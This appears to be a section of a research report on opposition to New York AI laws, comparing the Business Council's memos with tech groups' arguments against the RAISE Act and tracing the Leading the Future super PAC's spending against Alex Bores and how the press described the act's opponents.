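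The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* concerns a 2026 bill that would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI had affected their hiring and layoffs. The Council argued that employers could not separate the effects of AI from those of ordinary restructuring or a weak economy, a reasonable objection to a requirement backed by fines. It also predicted that federal law would soon override the bill. In June 2026, however, the Politico article *Big Tech takes a drubbing in Albany* described Congress as "hopelessly deadlocked" while states passed their own technology laws.

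In the same article, Zuber summarized the Council's attitude to the technology industry, saying that New York should be "rolling out the red carpet" for it and that "there should be guardrails in place, but let's also protect that growth". He did not name any guardrails that the Council would accept.

### How its arguments compare with the technology groups'

The table shows which of the technology groups' arguments against the RAISE Act the Council later used in its own memos.

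| Subject of the Council's memo | Vague or overbroad terms | Liability for what others do | Harm to small firms | Conflict with federal or other states' laws | Companies leaving or withholding products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York AI Act, April 20, 2026 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Chatbots and licensed professions, April 28, 2026 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Chatbot features for minors, May 9, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
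| Notices on generative AI, undated | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Reports on AI and jobs, undated | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |

The Council and the industry largely agreed on the New York AI Act. The Business Software Alliance had objected to the audits and private lawsuits in June 2025, and the Council made the same objections at greater length. The Council's warning that auditors could "control which products are allowed to launch" also resembles what the investors had said about audits in the RAISE Act. Its claim that existing law is enough is similar to the May 12 letter published by the R Street Institute, which called for "enforcing existing laws against harmful misuse" instead of new rules for AI models.

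The groups differed more over what should replace the bills. NetChoice (2025) treated AI as a national issue that a "web of state laws" could only damage. The Council usually asked New York to copy another state. It recommended Connecticut's privacy law in its 2025 agenda and Colorado's privacy law in the NY HIPA campaign. It also recommended Colorado's disclosure rule for generative AI and California's SB 243 for chatbots and children. It argued that New York should leave the matter to Congress only in the memo on jobs. Its preference for copying other states is closer to Tech:NYC's position in late 2025, when Tech:NYC wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law.

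The Council also focused on different people than the AI Alliance and CCIA did. Its examples are shops, tutors, doctors and personnel departments. None of its five memos mentions frontier models or open models, which were central to those two groups' case against the RAISE Act.

### Why the Council may have stayed out of the RAISE Act fight

The Council may have stayed silent on the RAISE Act because it speaks mainly for deployers, and the act put no duties on them. This is an inference, since the Council has never explained its silence, but its memos mostly support it. In them, the Council repeatedly raises the costs for ordinary businesses that use AI, and it asks most often for protection from lawsuits. The RAISE Act let only the attorney general sue, as the Council recommended in its memo on chatbots and minors.

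The same memo is also the best evidence against the explanation, because it shows that by May 2026, at least, the Council was willing to speak for companies that build AI models. In it, the Council defended "upstream model developers and cloud infrastructure providers" and argued that they should not be liable for products they do not control. NetChoice and the May 12 signatories had said much the same about the RAISE Act a year earlier.

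The explanation also does not account for the Council's apparent silence when the Senate passed the New York AI Act in June 2025, even though the bill would have regulated many of the Council's own members. Timing may be the reason, since the bill never passed the Assembly, leaving no veto to request, and the Council's small staff put much of its effort that year into bills that had reached Hochul. The RAISE Act did reach her but did not apply to most employers. The technology bill the Council fought was NY HIPA, which had passed both houses and would have affected employers of every kind.

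## How did the super PAC campaign fit in, and how did the press describe the opponents?

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with money from AI investors and executives, spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. He narrowly lost the June 2026 Democratic primary, though the winner was a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed both this campaign and part of the 2025 lobbying against the act. The Council has no known tie to the campaign.

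### Leading the Future and its donors

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC network Leading the Future launched with around $100 million in August 2025, two months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* names the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity as early backers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

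The Leading the Future network wants Congress to regulate AI lightly and to override state laws. According to Common Dreams, its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican operative, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative who was once chief of staff to former New York governor Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto had also advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* describes Leading the Future as an attempt to repeat the crypto industry's success in 2024, when the industry spent over $130 million and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The network's Think Big arm works in Democratic races, and its American Mission arm works in Republican ones.

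### The advertisements against Bores

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025. He was running for an open House seat in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, and Hochul had not yet decided what to do with the RAISE Act. The network's leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, Bores (2026) recalled that they first pledged to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised this to at least $10 million. He also wrote that they had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

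Think Big's first ad, in December, cost nearly $120,000 and attacked Bores' support for AI regulation. The second was about his years at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and included the line "ICE is powered by Bores' tech", Wright reported in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. It had little to do with AI policy, and Think Big put $326,000 into it in January.

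City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) covers the dispute that followed. Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad false and defamatory. His time at Palantir overlapped with its ICE contract, but he says he never worked on it and kept immigration work out of the Justice Department contract he did work on. Vlasto replied by demanding that Bores disclose everything he had done at the company, but did not point to any ICE work by Bores. Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was himself a donor to the network. Vlasto said Lonsdale's money had gone to the Republican arm and not to Think Big.

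By June the message had changed again. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. Two supported him, and the third, from Think Big, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. By corporate interests, Vlasto usually meant Anthropic.

The change of subject made sense in such a Democratic district. San Francisco Public Press cites polls in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, so attacking Bores for sponsoring it was unlikely to win many votes.

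### Who spent what

Public First, a rival network that the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson founded in late 2025, spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Published totals differ, partly because reporters counted on different dates and included different groups. The table gives the figures that are most consistent with one another.

| Spender | Purpose | Approximate amount |
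|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Public First | For Bores | $13 million |
| Other groups and donors | For Bores | $5–6 million |
| A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The lower figure for Leading the Future, $7.6 million, comes from an Associated Press story in Newsday before the vote. The best check on the Public First figure is Sledge's analysis of federal election filings, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, which matches the figure in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Stan's figure of $15 million is too high to fit Sledge's total.

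The largest pro-Bores totals include other groups. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports more than $18 million, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports $19 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged about $3.5 million. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, reports that another new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, drew on a teachers' union, the Working Families Party and other progressive groups. Outside spending on all the candidates passed $40 million.

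Rogelberg's description of two AI companies spending $27 million is too simple. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's side, but Carson told the Associated Press that he had already raised $30 million elsewhere. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its money to an associated nonprofit and barred its use on elections, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. If the ban covered the full $20 million, Anthropic did not directly pay for the ads, though its gift may have freed other money for them. On the other side, OpenAI distanced itself from Brockman's donations.

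### Did the campaign succeed?

Lasher, a state assemblymember, won on June 23 with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Unlike Bores, he also supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted. Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, told Politico that Carson and other advocates of AI regulation were trying to explain away the defeat: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Kovacevich had an interest here, since his group signed the May 12 letter against the act. He made a more useful point to Rogelberg, that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million in attack ads might well avoid AI regulation, regardless of who won.

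Supporters of regulation think the campaign backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money AI safety groups could raise. Even Dean Ball, whom OpenAI was about to hire, said it wasn't crazy to argue that the network should have backed Bores, since Lasher might be worse for the industry.

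The ads probably did not decide the race by themselves. Lasher had endorsements from Hochul, Bloomberg and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, as well as the $10 million from Bloomberg's super PAC. There is also little reason to treat the vote as a referendum on AI, which voters ranked 29th of 39 issues in a national survey that Rogelberg cites. Calvin's claim about a backlash is plausible, at least for donors, since Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates.

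The campaign achieved very little on policy in this district. The network never endorsed an alternative to Bores, and the nomination went to another supporter of the law that the network was punishing him for.

Legislators also seem to fear the super PAC less than they did. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on this scale. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

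Leading the Future also did poorly in November. It spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest expenditure on a competitive race, and the candidate lost. White (2026) reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Brown won a Senate seat again in Ohio despite $64 million in crypto spending. Brown's 2024 defeat had been the main advertisement for the strategy Leading the Future copied. In September, Bores started a nonprofit called Who Decides to help organizations that work on AI policy. It had raised $10 million by its launch, according to Gioino (2026) in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*.

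### Links to the 2025 lobbying

Andreessen Horowitz is the clearest link between the lobbying and the election campaign. It supported the American Innovators Network, which lobbied and advertised against the RAISE Act, and it was a founding donor to Leading the Future. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported on August 4 that the firm and the startup investor Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" to get Hochul to veto the bill. Leading the Future launched the same month.

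Ron Conway, another link, signed the investors' letter of May 29. San Francisco Public Press calls him a principal backer of Leading the Future, though most other accounts don't include him in their short lists of donors. He and Tech:NYC raised money for Hochul, which connects the trade group to him and to the governor, but not to the super PAC.

San Francisco Public Press credits Leading the Future with a three-month campaign to change the act, including an effort to "champion responsible AI". Transformer found that phrase in a lobbying contract of the American Innovators Network, so the newspaper seems to have confused two organizations that shared a funder. Gounardes also saw them as parts of one effort, and said that the business groups had attacked Bores by "activating their political arm". The shared funder makes that view reasonable, but it is not evidence that the two organizations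 coordinated.

The other connections are shared views. NetChoice and Tech:NYC, like Leading the Future, opposed rules that differ from state to state, but that does not show a payment or a joint plan. Meta helped fund three of the groups that opposed the act, but it put its own election money, $65 million, into two other super PACs that worked mostly in California.

Leading the Future eventually accepted the amended RAISE Act, according to the Associated Press, but continued to call Bores's views extreme. Almost all of its spending against him came after Hochul signed the bill in December, so the ads had little chance to affect the law. But the network had already named Bores as its target and then promised $10 million while Hochul was considering her rewrite. Whether this threat influenced her or the sponsors is unknown.

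None of the coverage of Leading the Future names the Council as a donor or partner. The Council was working with Bores on his plan to repeal outdated laws when Think Big began its ads. Checking every donor in the federal filings would be a stronger test, but even that might miss a connection. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge, notes that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

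### How the press described the opponents

Reporters had no standard name for the act's opponents. The table groups 28 news articles and columns, published from May 2025 to June 2026, by how each mainly described the people fighting the act or Bores.

| Main description | Articles | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Technology groups, the technology industry or its lobbyists | 7 | May–December 2025 |
| A named organization or super PAC and its backers | 7 | November 2025–June 2026 |
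| Rival camps in the fight over AI regulation | 6 | Early 2026–June 2026 |
| AI developers, the AI industry or "oligarchs" | 4 | December 2025–June 2026 |
| "Big Tech" | 2 | December 2025 |
| Venture capitalists | 1 | August 2025 |
| One lobbying campaign on both coasts | 1 | Early 2026 |

These articles came from web searches on the act and the primary, so they are not a random sample, and some could fit more than one row. The comparison uses the full text of ten articles and only headlines, summaries or excerpts for the other 18. Five of those 18 are behind paywalls, four from Bloomberg and one from Pluribus News.

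Early coverage was the most specific about trade associations. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) named five signatories of the May 12 letter in its opening paragraphs. In November, Bloomberg Government named NetChoice and the American Innovators Network. Pluribus News' *Lobbying push reheats as AI bill heads to Hochul* referred vaguely but accurately to "industry groups, venture capitalists and technology interests".

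The term "Big Tech" became common when Hochul rewrote the bill. The American Prospect's *Hochul Caves to Big Tech on AI Safety Bill* (2025) used it as its own description, while Fox News attributed the complaint about "Big Tech pressure" to Democratic lawmakers. The sponsors also used it in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, called Leading the Future a "Big Tech super PAC". The term fits NetChoice and CCIA, which Google and Meta help fund, but it fits Leading the Future less well because that group's best-known donors are investors, individual executives and a startup.

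Once the super PAC entered the race, it drew most of the attention. Field, writing in The Verge, took unusual care to distinguish it from the AI Alliance, a nonprofit. Politico and Rogelberg quoted Kovacevich as a commentator on the primary without mentioning that Chamber of Progress had opposed the RAISE Act.

By June 2026, many reporters were describing the industry as divided. The Associated Press wrote that "another wing of Silicon Valley" was supporting Bores, and Gizmodo called the split a "civil war". These descriptions were more accurate than the primary-day headline of Janssen (2026), *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, which described the industry as trying to "tank" Bores. By then his supporters, some of them with ties to Anthropic, had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

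No article in the sample described a formal alliance between technology companies and general business groups. San Francisco Public Press came closest when it described a "bicoastal lobbying campaign", but it named only technology companies, their investors and their trade groups as participants. Bores told Gioino in September 2026 that the opposition had always been "a small subset of Silicon Valley". His description leaves out the Washington think tanks and the New Yorkers who wrote columns against his bill.

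The Council does not appear in the ten full articles or in the available parts of the other 18. Press coverage of it in these months concerned Bores's repeal plan and Zuber's comments on the 2026 session.
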